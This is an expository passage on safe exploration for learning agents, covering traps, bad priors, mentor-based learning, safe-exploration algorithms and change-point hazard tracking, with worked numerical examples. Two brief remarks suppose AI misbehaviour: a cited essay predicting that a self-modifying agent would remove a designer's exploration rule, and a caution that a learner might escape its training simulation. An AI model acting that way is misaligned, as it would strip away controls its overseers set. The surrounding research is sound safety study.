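In the previous section, a robot retested an avoided route on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so its average loss from testing fell towards zero. If each test has a 5% chance of destroying the robot, it has an 8% chance of surviving the 49 tests up to trip 2,401 and a 0.6% chance of surviving the 100 tests up to trip 10,000. The tests become rarer but never stop, so the robot is certain to fall into the trap eventually.

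Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that follows a computable probability distribution, the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value still attainable from its position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. An agent in a trap can still meet both standards by doing as well as it can from there.

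The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach the maximum. The agent can get the highest reward repeatedly, but it can't settle into near-perfect rewards for good. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible probability.

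If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of self-destruction without losing most of its other abilities. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, where either the event happens or opportunities for it stop recurring with positive frequency.

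The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. There is another computable environment that matches the true one so far, but where one more try would bring maximal reward for ever.
3. In that environment the agent would never make the extra try, so its value would stay below the best attainable and it would not be asymptotically optimal.
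4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recurring situation.
5. If destruction stays accessible, one of these courses destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability ε each time. The chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

The result covers the version of Thompson sampling designed for general environments, which explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. But it does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, which could be after any practical mission has ended. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. If an engineer can rule out the possibility that an untried action leads to very high reward, the agent no longer has that reason to try it. The theorem is therefore an objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal, and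 an agent with a more modest goal can still learn.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior does not have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming and 1/[2(i + 1)(i + 2)] to its being step i. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 10%. Value is a weighted average of rewards, so always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5.

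At step 0, there is a 1/4 probability that action 1 already pays. If the agent tries it once and returns to action 0 after a disappointment, the value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switch up to that step and raises the probability that the switch never comes to 102/103. The value of another try is then at most

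(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the switch comes at step 150, the agent forgoes half a unit at every step afterwards.

There is no trap in this example, and the agent stops, like the fox, because another try is no longer worth the expected loss. The same reasoning can keep an agent out of traps. AIXI, a theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments, may also stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay on decision theory, objects more strongly to rules that force an agent to explore, since the untried actions include launching a nuclear arsenal. It predicts that an agent able to modify itself would probably remove such a rule, though one commenter doubts this.

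### Priors that no agent can learn

Stopping helps an agent only if it has not yet entered the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. The agent has two actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and it can't tell which is which.

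Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, points out that a prior containing traps will usually be unlearnable. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's Bayesian regret (its regret averaged over the prior) goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, meaning as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose Heaven pays 1 a step, Hell pays 0, and each action is equally likely to be the good one. If the agent can go back after a mistake, it tries an action and changes to the other if necessary. Half the time it loses the first step's reward, which has a weight of 1 − γ in the average, so its regret is

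(1 − γ)/2

and this vanishes as γ approaches 1. If the first choice is final, the regret is 1/2 for every γ. An agent in Hell can be as patient as it likes, but it has no way to use what it has learned.

Some priors with traps are still learnable. If a sign at the start shows which action leads to Heaven, the agent can read it first and have almost no regret. But Kosoy notes that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

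Calibrated caution judges an action by the true hazard, so no algorithm can guarantee it under an unlearnable prior, even if the prior is right. Another comment on *Musings on Exploration* explains that this depends partly on how the problem is described. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and action B with probability 50%, and otherwise both lead to hell. If these are chances within a single world, A is the best policy and an agent that takes it has no regret. If each combination of outcomes is instead a separate possible world, and the two outcomes are independent, someone who knew which world they were in would reach heaven 85% of the time. An agent that takes A then has a regret of 0.15, although its behavior is the same. The commenter concludes that designers can't expect an agent to handle every trap, but can aim for one that acts optimally according to the designers'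 beliefs.

### Fear that no experience can correct

An agent that acts optimally by its beliefs does badly if those beliefs are bad, and traps can keep it from ever correcting a bad prior. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), showed that some priors make AIXI follow a fixed policy for as long as it expects a minimum of reward from that policy. Such a prior gives most of its probability to a world where any departure from the policy sends the agent to hell, a state with no further reward. While the agent follows the policy, this world behaves as the agent would otherwise expect, so no observation makes it less probable.

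For example, suppose obedience earns 0.5 a step and the agent assigns a 60% probability to a world that punishes disobedience in this way. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.4, so the agent always obeys. The fearful robot with the prior Beta(1, 19) could escape by planning further ahead, because it expected to use what it learned on later trips. This agent expects that it probably won't get to use what it learns.

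*Musings on Exploration* doubts that such fears would be a problem in practice. A physical law whose only effect is to penalise one particular action takes extra information to describe, so a prior that favours simple worlds gives it less weight. There also tends to be other evidence of real dangers. For example, people can learn from small tests and models that firing a nuclear arsenal would be disastrous.

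The reply about simplicity is weaker than the one about clues. Leike and Hutter construct their priors by changing the universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language that determines how simple each world is. A designer who relies on simplicity therefore still has to choose a good language. The commenter who discussed heaven and hell also warns of simple hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then predict wrongly. The agent would have no earlier evidence to rely on at that moment.

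### Moves that the agent can undo

An agent can't learn about traps by falling into them, so it needs another source of knowledge. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a prior belief about how the world works and observations that let the agent judge a move before making it. The agent has a home state, and an operator may recall it at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled, some return policy would get it home with probability at least δ, averaged over both chance and the agent's beliefs.

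The agent has to choose a single return policy for all the worlds it considers possible. If the way home leads through one passage in half of these worlds and another in the rest, the agent can be certain that a way back exists and still not know which passage to take. Planning with an average of the possible worlds can also make an unsafe policy look safe.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the algorithm rejects some δ-safe policies. In one small test, it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

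In another simulation, built from real elevation data, a rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
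| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Even the most cautious rover in the table learned more than twice as much as the unrestricted one, which soon got stuck in a crater. A rover constrained by the average of the possible worlds did as badly as the unrestricted one. Accepting somewhat more risk than the most cautious rover did increased learning, but the test covered only one area of Mars, and the measure counts only information, not the loss of a rover.

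The guarantee holds only if the belief about the terrain is right, so it depends on the tracker's first premise. The agent must also be able to gather evidence from a distance, because if it learns about a move only by making it, it can't tell beforehand whether it could return. Since the algorithm treats the current position as home each time it replans, the 2% risk applies to each plan, not the whole mission.

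### Practising where catastrophe is harmless

Simulation lets an agent encounter catastrophes without being harmed by them. The online post *Online Learning 2* develops Jessica Taylor's version of this idea. The learner first tries several options in a simulation, or human overseers evaluate its choices without carrying them out. It must then pick one option to use for real. To calculate an option's payoff, the learner's risk of catastrophe under that option is divided by a very small number, the risk tolerance, and the result is subtracted from the reward. Even a tiny risk therefore outweighs the reward.

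With high probability, a standard learning algorithm can find an option whose average payoff is within a chosen margin of the best. But it needs more tests as the risk tolerance shrinks, because the situations that cause a catastrophe rarely come up. Taylor's learner instead draws test cases from a guess about where each option is most dangerous. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every situation at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the true distribution of catastrophes. The number of tests needed for the same guarantee then depends on this fraction instead of the risk tolerance.

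Suppose an option fails only in one kind of situation, which comes up once in a million cases. A tester who draws cases at random needs about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If the tester instead guesses which situations are dangerous, and a tenth of the cases drawn this way are of the dangerous kind, 29 cases give the same chance.

The learner must also know how often each situation will come up in real use, and at least one option must be free of catastrophic risk. According to the post, finding a guess with a grain of truth for every option may be very difficult. Practice is also no longer harmless if the learner can escape from the simulation.

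### Asking a mentor

In Heaven or Hell, an agent needs only one answer from someone who knows the way. Kosoy's delegative learning (2019) builds on this by letting the agent hand over a decision when it suspects a trap. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent observes the full state of a world with finitely many states, and it takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. The mentor must avoid unsafe actions and have a nonzero chance of choosing the best one. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent's average regret then goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so the agent can learn with help what it couldn't learn alone. The result also assumes a finite number of hypotheses, and its bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

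Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for the general environments of their theorem. Mentee is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. It starts with limited uncertainty, so it can't keep learning a lot forever. They prove that, with probability 1, the probability of deferring tends to zero and Mentee's policy is in the long run at least as valuable as the mentor's. The proof requires that Mentee's prior include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly matter to Mentee.

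In tests on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew the traps' locations but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the second guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from the same position, so Mentee could satisfy it inside a trap where the mentor would do just as badly. Cohen and colleagues accept that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself by doing what it wrongly believes is best.

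A stricter approach counts every catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define regret as the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They first prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

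In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is split into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help with the others. An agent that rarely asks for help has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many of them that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

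To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe. They also assume local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, and asks for help when the proposed action has no precedent in a similar situation. If n numbers describe each situation and the other features of the problem stay fixed, then over T steps

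expected regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n + 1)) × log T

expected number of questions is at most of order T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) × log T

The total probability of any additional catastrophe therefore tends to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks a question. The agent never has to see a failure, which is a great advantage over a hazard tracker when failures are fatal. But the share of steps with a question can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula has the agent asking on 10% of the first million steps if n is 1 and 72% if n is 10.

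The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds the goal of earning reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. Under similar assumptions, total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question tend to zero. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so the agent's regret includes everything it loses in a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such a world.

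An agent with a mentor no longer has to survive its own experiments, but the mentor must already know how to stay safe. Both papers measure the agent against the mentor, so if the mentor's policy leads to a catastrophe, an agent that matches it may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

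## Hazards that change over time

An agent that survives and keeps observing can still act on outdated evidence, for example after a bridge corrodes or a company rewrites the software that drives its cars. The fifth premise of the argument for the tracker requires only that the hazard rate be stable or that the model account for its changes. The standard Beta-Bernoulli and Gamma-Poisson updates assume a stable rate, and they respond very slowly if it changes.

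### A long record slows the tracker

Suppose the robot has crossed the short route 10,000 times with ten failures, which is the expected number at a hazard rate of 0.001. Then a flood damages the bridge and the rate jumps to 0.05, so each crossing now loses 1.5 units on average. After so many crossings the prior hardly matters, and the robot's estimate is close to the overall frequency of failures. If failures come at the expected pace, the estimate reaches the threshold after n more crossings, where

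(10 + 0.05n)/(10,000 + n) = 0.02

The robot needs about 6,300 crossings, including about 315 failures. It needs so many because the update gives a crossing from before the flood the same weight as one made yesterday.

The robot gives up the route only after losing all 9,500 units it earned before the flood. The route breaks even at a failure frequency of 0.02, so the overall frequency reaches 0.02 just when the new losses equal the old gains. By then, the robot's 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.018 to 0.022, which contains neither the rate before the flood nor the rate after it. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the safe record. If the robot had recorded 100 failures in 100,000 crossings before the flood, it would need about 63,000 more crossings before giving up the route.

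### Forgetting old evidence

The simplest remedy is to let old evidence fade. Before the robot adds each new outcome, it multiplies both of its pseudo-counts by 0.99. A crossing made 100 steps ago then counts for 37% of a new one, and all past crossings together never count for more than 100. Once the robot has made a few hundred crossings, its estimate follows the classic Rescorla–Wagner rule with a constant learning rate of 0.01. If the estimate stands at 0.001 when the flood comes, its average value t crossings later is

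0.05 − 0.049 × 0.99ᵗ

This passes 0.02 after about 49 crossings, with two or three failures and a loss of about 74 units instead of 9,500.

The disadvantage is that each failure now adds about 0.01 to the estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.001, two failures no more than nine crossings apart push it over the threshold. Such pairs are rare if the true rate is 0.001. But on a route with a rate of 0.01, where each crossing is still worth 0.5 units, the estimate would pass the threshold about once every 300 crossings if the robot kept crossing.

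| Discount per crossing | Total weight of past crossings | Crossings until the average estimate reaches 0.02 | Rise after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 and growing | about 6,300 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 490 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 100 | about 49 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 20 | about 10 | 0.05 |

A discount of 0.1% looks like the best compromise for this robot, but only because the size of the jump is fixed in this example. A discount of 5% is useless here because any single failure raises the alarm.

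Long periods without a failure cause the opposite error, because the robot discounts old failures until they barely affect its estimate. Suppose a failure loses 5,000 units, so that the threshold is 0.0002. If the true rate is 0.001, the robot should never use the route. Assume also that it watches other vehicles on the route, so it gets fresh evidence even when it stays away. With a discount of 1%, a failure raises its estimate to about 0.01, but 390 safe exposures bring the estimate back below 0.0002. About two thirds of the time, the last failure was more than 390 exposures ago, so the robot would use the route most of the time and lose an average of 4 units per crossing.

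### Estimating when the last change happened

With a fixed discount, the tracker forgets old evidence at the same rate whether or not the hazard has changed. A better tracker would keep old evidence while the hazard is stable and discard it after a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives an exact method for this. The tracker estimates the run length, the number of exposures since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, along with a separate set of pseudo-counts based only on the exposures in that run. It also needs a change rate H, which Adams and MacKay call the hazard function, a term from statistics. After each exposure, the tracker performs five steps.

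1. For every run length, it calculates how probable the new outcome was, using that run's pseudo-counts.
2. It multiplies the old probability of each run length by this figure and by 1 − H. The result is the growth probability, for the case in which the run goes on and becomes one exposure longer.
3. It multiplies the old probability of each run length by the same figure and by H, and adds up the results. The sum is the reset probability, for the case in which a change has just occurred and the run length is back at zero.
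4. It divides all of these numbers by their total, so that they add up to one.
5. It adds the new outcome to the pseudo-counts of every continuing run, and gives the new run the original prior.

To predict the next exposure, the tracker averages the predictions of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

In a simplified example, the robot considers only two possibilities besides a change now. Either nothing has changed for 10,000 crossings, or a change occurred 20 crossings ago, with one failure since. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the recent change, uses Beta(1, 99) as the prior for each new run, and assumes a change rate of 0.001. It then fails on the next crossing.

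| Run | Probability before the failure | Hazard estimate before | Probability after the failure | Hazard estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 crossings | 90% | 0.0011 | 37% | 0.0012 |
| 20 crossings | 10% | 0.0167 | 63% | 0.0248 |
| New run | | | 0.1% | 0.0100 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0026 | | 0.0160 |

The failure was about fifteen times as probable under the short run as under the long one, so most of the probability moves to the short run. The robot's overall estimate rises sixfold, although neither run's own estimate changes much. A second failure soon afterwards would raise the overall estimate to about 0.03, and the robot would go around instead of crossing. If the crossing had been safe, the overall estimate would have stayed at about 0.0026.

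The list of run lengths grows by one with every exposure. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their total probability is below a limit such as 0.0001, after which the average amount of work per step depends on the typical time between changes. An approximation described in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* does without the list. It keeps one estimate and recalculates the learning rate each time:

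learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just occurred, and τ measures how uncertain the learner already was about the current state. A surprising outcome raises Ω towards 1, so the learner almost entirely replaces its old estimate instead of adjusting it.

Adams and MacKay tested the exact method on measurements from a borehole, on share prices, and on the dates of coal mine explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. For the explosions they used the Gamma-Poisson update with one week as the unit of time and an average of 1,000 weeks between changes in the rate. Their prior was Gamma(1, 1), which is equivalent to having seen one explosion in one week. That rate is far too high, but the prior has the weight of only one week of data, so a few months without an explosion are enough to correct it.

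In a tracker for a constant hazard, a bad prior matters only at the start. A change-point tracker returns to its prior after every change, so the prior's influence returns too. If the robot's prior were Beta(1, 999), the robot would be as bold after each change as it was at the start. The method also assumes that the new rate is independent of the old one, which fits sudden flood damage to a bridge better than slow corrosion.

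### Learning how often changes happen

Someone still has to set the change rate, and the value chosen can determine what the robot does. If the robot in the example had assumed a change rate ten times higher, its odds on a recent change would have been about ten times higher. The same failure would then have raised its estimate to 0.023, which is above the threshold.

Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, let the tracker learn this number too (the "hazard rate" of their title is the change rate). Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, set out the simplest version, in which the change rate is constant. Each step either contains a change or doesn't, so the tracker can apply the Beta-Bernoulli update one level up. With a uniform prior, after c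 changes in t steps, the probability of a change at the next step is

(c + 1)/(t + 2)

The tracker can't observe changes directly, so it keeps a joint probability for every combination of run length and number of changes so far. It updates these probabilities together, using the same growth and reset steps. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of time steps, so in practice the tracker has to discard most of them.

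The change rate is even harder to estimate than the rate of a rare failure. Two changes in 10,000 steps give an estimated change rate of 0.0003, with a relative standard deviation of 58%, even when the number of changes is known for certain. The change rate may itself change, for instance when a site becomes busier. Wilson and colleagues' full method allows for a change rate that is constant for a while and then shifts, but it requires evidence that changes have become more or less frequent, and few failure records are long enough to contain it.

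### Chance clusters and real changes

Rare failures can cluster by chance. If ten failures fall at random among 10,000 crossings, there is a 61% chance that at least two of them lie within 100 crossings of each other. Over those 100 crossings, the failure rate appears to be 0.02, though the overall rate is 0.001. A tracker that treated every such pair as a sign of increased hazard would usually be wrong.

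There is a limit to how well any method can do. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound on the average delay between a change and its detection. Suppose the rate goes from p₁ to p₂, and the tracker may raise a false alarm before the change with a probability of at most δ. If δ is small, the average delay is at least about

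ln(1/δ)/D, where D = p₂ ln(p₂/p₁) + (1 − p₂) ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. It measures how much an average crossing raises the log odds of the new rate. The bound holds strictly only in the limit, as δ goes to zero and the record before the change becomes very long. With δ set to 1%, it is a rough guide.

| Old rate | New rate | Lowest average delay, in crossings | Expected failures in that time |
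|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | about 31 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 330 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | about 11,900 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | about 680 | 0.7 |

The damaged bridge is an easy case, and the crude 1% discount does quite well on it, needing 49 crossings when the minimum is about 31. A change that only doubles the rate takes nearly 12,000 crossings to detect. If the rate doubles more often than that, no tracker can keep up by counting failures. A fall from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about twice as long to detect as the opposite rise, because the only sign of it is that failures don't occur.

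The small changes that are hardest to detect often matter least for the robot's choice of route, as with two nearly equal rates. But a doubling from 0.015 to 0.03 would take the rate past the threshold, and the same bound gives an average detection delay of at least about 780 crossings, at 0.5 units each.

The kind of clustering Salako and Zhao studied makes tracking harder still. If one failure makes the next more likely, a burst of failures is real but temporary, and a change-point tracker will report one change at the start of the burst and another at its end. This misdescribes how the failures arise, but it is still useful because the robot should stay away during the burst.

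### A car in a new city

Sometimes the agent knows exactly when the change happened because its operators caused it. A company that moves a self-driving car to another city or installs new software has to decide how much of the old record still counts. Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative method to this case. The assessor is again 90% confident that the car in city A meets the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate, and also states a confidence φ that the car is at least as safe in city B as in city A. The aim is to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver in city B.

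Among all the priors that agree with these statements, the least favourable one has only three points.

| Death rate in city A | Death rate in city B | Probability | With φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | At the goal | φ − 10% | 70% |
| At the human rate | At the human rate | 10% | 10% |
| At the floor, almost zero | At the human rate | 100% − φ | 20% |

If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous than city A, φ is 100% and the third possibility is ruled out. Miles in A then count fully for B, so after 69 million miles without a death in A, the car needs no testing in B. After the same record in A, the car still has to drive about 19 million miles in B if φ is 99%, and about 170 million if φ is 80%.

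The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that were enough in city A, even though the assessor started there with no road record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the 69 million rested on 90% confidence that the car met the goal in A. Nobody has expressed that confidence about B. The assessor has said only that B is probably no worse than A, which guarantees just 70% confidence that the car meets the goal in B. Discarding the old record and starting again would require fewer miles only if the assessor could justify 90% confidence for B directly. If φ were 10% or less, the method would guarantee no confidence that the car met the goal in B, however far it drove.

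More miles without a death in city A help at first, because they are evidence against the second row of the table. They can't be evidence against the third row, in which the car is almost perfect in A and dangerous in B, but they slowly become evidence against the first, since even a car at the goal causes a death about once in nine billion miles. With φ at 80%, the required distance in B falls to a minimum of about 160 million miles when the record in A reaches about 360 million miles, and then rises. After ten billion miles in A without a death, the car would need about 260 million in B.

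With φ at 99%, the car needs no test miles in B if it has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles in A. Above that range, it needs test miles in B again. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case, because a car at the goal would be unlikely to produce such a good record in A.

This follows from the stated beliefs, but few assessors would hold exactly those beliefs. Under the worst prior, a car that is nearly perfect in city A is always dangerous in city B. An assessor who thinks that an almost perfect car in one city is probably very good in another can add that as a constraint, which would remove much of the effect. The more practical lesson is that even a small doubt has a large effect, since going from certainty to 99% adds 19 million miles, more than a quarter of the original test.

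### Flood insurance after a flood

Homeowners could look up how often floods occur, so their insurance purchases can show how they weigh old evidence. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how many Americans bought flood insurance before and after large regional floods. Homeowners decide every year whether to renew. A federal programme sets prices by zone and doesn't raise them for a home that has flooded, so a change in purchases probably reflects a change in beliefs.

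The main data cover 1990 to 2007 and include 643 floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration. These floods struck 92% of the counties in the sample at least once, and the median county had three. For each community, Gallagher compared policies per person in every year with the level in the year before a flood, adjusting for lasting differences between communities and for yearly changes in each state. The comparison assumes that the year in which a flood strikes is random. Consistent with this assumption, purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood.

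In the year of a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by 8%. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, then shrank steadily until it was indistinguishable from zero after nine years. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one showed about a third of the increase. They reacted just as strongly when the flood was far away, or when it hit a county whose flood history differed from their own.

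Gallagher tested whether a Beta-Bernoulli learner would reproduce this jump and decline. The model uses the county's floods since 1958 and weights them equally. In a rough illustration that ignores the prior, a county has had eight floods in 50 years. A ninth makes the estimated rate an eighth higher than it would otherwise have been, and nine years later the estimate is still about a tenth higher. The effect hardly fades, whereas the observed effect disappeared. If the model discounts old floods by 10% a year, one more flood raises the estimate by about 60%, and most of this increase is gone after nine years. In Gallagher's simulations, the model without discounting could not match both the jump and the decline, and the best-fitting version always discounted old floods.

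The homeowners apparently acted as if the hazard changed, although Gallagher assumes that it didn't. The official flood maps hardly changed over the period, and a statistical test found no sign that floods in one year affected the chance of floods in the next. If the assumption is right, forgetting was a mistake that would leave people underinsured in the long run. Forgetting may become less of a mistake because, as *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) notes, disaster-scale floods will probably become more frequent as the climate warms.

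Individual homeowners may not have forgotten anything. The data are counts of policies by community, so they can't show whether the same people dropped their insurance or uninsured newcomers replaced them. If residents know only about floods since they arrived, and about 5.5% of people move each year, learning without any discounting can also produce the pattern. The evidence for this is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but counties with more people moving in did not show a significantly different response. A third explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which involves no Bayesian learning.

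In a blog summary of the study, Gallagher compares floods with an earlier case in which people learned about a cancer risk. An ordinary Bayesian learning model fit people's responses in that case well. The cancers had all occurred within three years, while floods are spread over decades, so people may handle evidence correctly only while it is recent.

### Whether people learn faster when things change often

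A learner should give recent outcomes more weight when the world is volatile, meaning the underlying probabilities change often. Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that people do this. Many later experiments have tested the finding, mostly with games in which people try to win money or points.

In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people played slot machines in two casinos, one stable and one volatile, and switched between them at random from trial to trial. They used a higher learning rate in the volatile casino, and a second experiment with 51 people and four blocks of 200 trials replicated the result. People therefore seem able to remember how changeable each place is.

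Outcomes can also be surprising because they are noisy. A learner should respond to noise by learning more slowly, since each outcome then reveals less. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports an experiment that varied volatility and noise separately. Learning rates rose with volatility (F(1,696) = 22.2, p < 0.001), but noise had no overall effect (p = 0.43). When volatility was low, more noise made people learn faster, when they should have learned more slowly. The rise with volatility was significant only when there was little noise. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* found a similar pattern in how people learned from good outcomes.

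Rare hazards are an extreme case of noise, because a single failure is nearly always a surprise and gives little evidence about whether the rate has changed. These experiments suggest that people do worst in this situation, but they don't establish it, because the outcomes in such games are common and harmless.

Other results contradict the original finding. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* describes a foraging game designed so that the best learner would learn faster in the volatile version. Adolescents and adults both learned more slowly there. They adapted instead by being less consistent in choosing the option that looked best. This brought them more reward, although anxious players were less able to adjust. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the experimental evidence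 as a whole "equivocal".

Part of the disagreement may come from the models that researchers fit to the choices. A person who often picks the second-best option can look like a fast learner in one model and a careless chooser in another. Tasks in which people state their predictions avoid this problem. In one such task, 30 people repeatedly predicted the next number in a sequence whose average had a 10% chance of changing without warning on each trial, except for a short period after each change when it stayed fixed. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* reports that a small set of simple prediction-error rules, run in parallel with different learning rates, best described their predictions. Such a mixture approximates the full change-point calculation with far less computation. But Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) later corrected errors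 in that article, one of which changed some of the results.

### Fears and assurances that go out of date

An agent that avoids a hazard can't notice when the hazard falls. Suppose the robot fails on its first two crossings and goes round from then on, with an estimate of 0.029. On its hundredth trip, engineers repair the short route and the failure rate drops to 0.001. A robot that assumes a constant rate keeps its estimate of 0.029 and forgoes 0.95 units a trip for as long as it works there. Discounting old evidence doesn't help if the discount is applied only when a new outcome arrives.

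A robot that models change does better, because its belief moves even without new evidence. With a change rate of 0.001 per trip, the probability that nothing has changed in t trips is 0.999ᵗ. If the rate has changed, the robot's best guess is the prior mean of 0.01. Its estimate is therefore

0.01 + 0.019 × 0.999ᵗ

This falls below 0.02 after about 660 trips, and the robot tries the short route again, even though it looks only one crossing ahead. If the route has been repaired, the robot finds out with little loss. If the rate is still 0.03, the robot loses about 17 units on average before its next failure. A robot that looked further ahead would retest sooner, because it would also count the value of what it might learn. The fixed schedules in the discussion of avoidance hurt an agent that already planned well in a stable world, whereas here the retest follows from the agent's own beliefs.

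The same happens in Mellor and Shapiro's version of Thompson sampling, which tracks changes for each option separately. The agent's belief about an option becomes more uncertain when it hasn't tried that option for a while, so a random draw from that belief will sometimes make the option look best. Mellor and Shapiro tested several variants in four artificial environments and on two real datasets, which covered clicks on news stories and exchange rates. On the real data, their methods did better than the other algorithms they tried.

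How soon the agent returns to a route depends on what rate it expects after a change. Mellor and Shapiro assume that a new rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the robot's estimate would drift up towards 0.5 while it stayed away, so it would never return if it looked only one crossing ahead. With Thompson sampling, it would eventually retest the route on about one trip in 50, because a uniform belief gives a 2% chance to rates below the threshold. The fearful robot with a prior mean of 0.05 would also stay away if it looked only one crossing ahead. If failures on the route are traps, a growing suspicion that the route may have improved is a poor reason to retest it.

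Evidence that a place is safe goes out of date, just as evidence of danger does. A robot that hasn't used a safe route for a year should be less sure of it than when it last went that way. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider a rover near the Moon's poles, where the light it needs for power and navigation comes and goes. If safety never changes, the area that a careful rover knows to be safe can only grow. If safety changes, that area can shrink until the rover has nowhere left to go. Before each move, their algorithm therefore checks that the rover could next reach a place that will still be safe by then. This works because the algorithm assumes a limit on how fast safety changes, so a place with a wide safety margin now will still be safe a few steps later. Wachi and colleagues leave out hazards that appear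 suddenly between one step and the next, for which no such margin exists.

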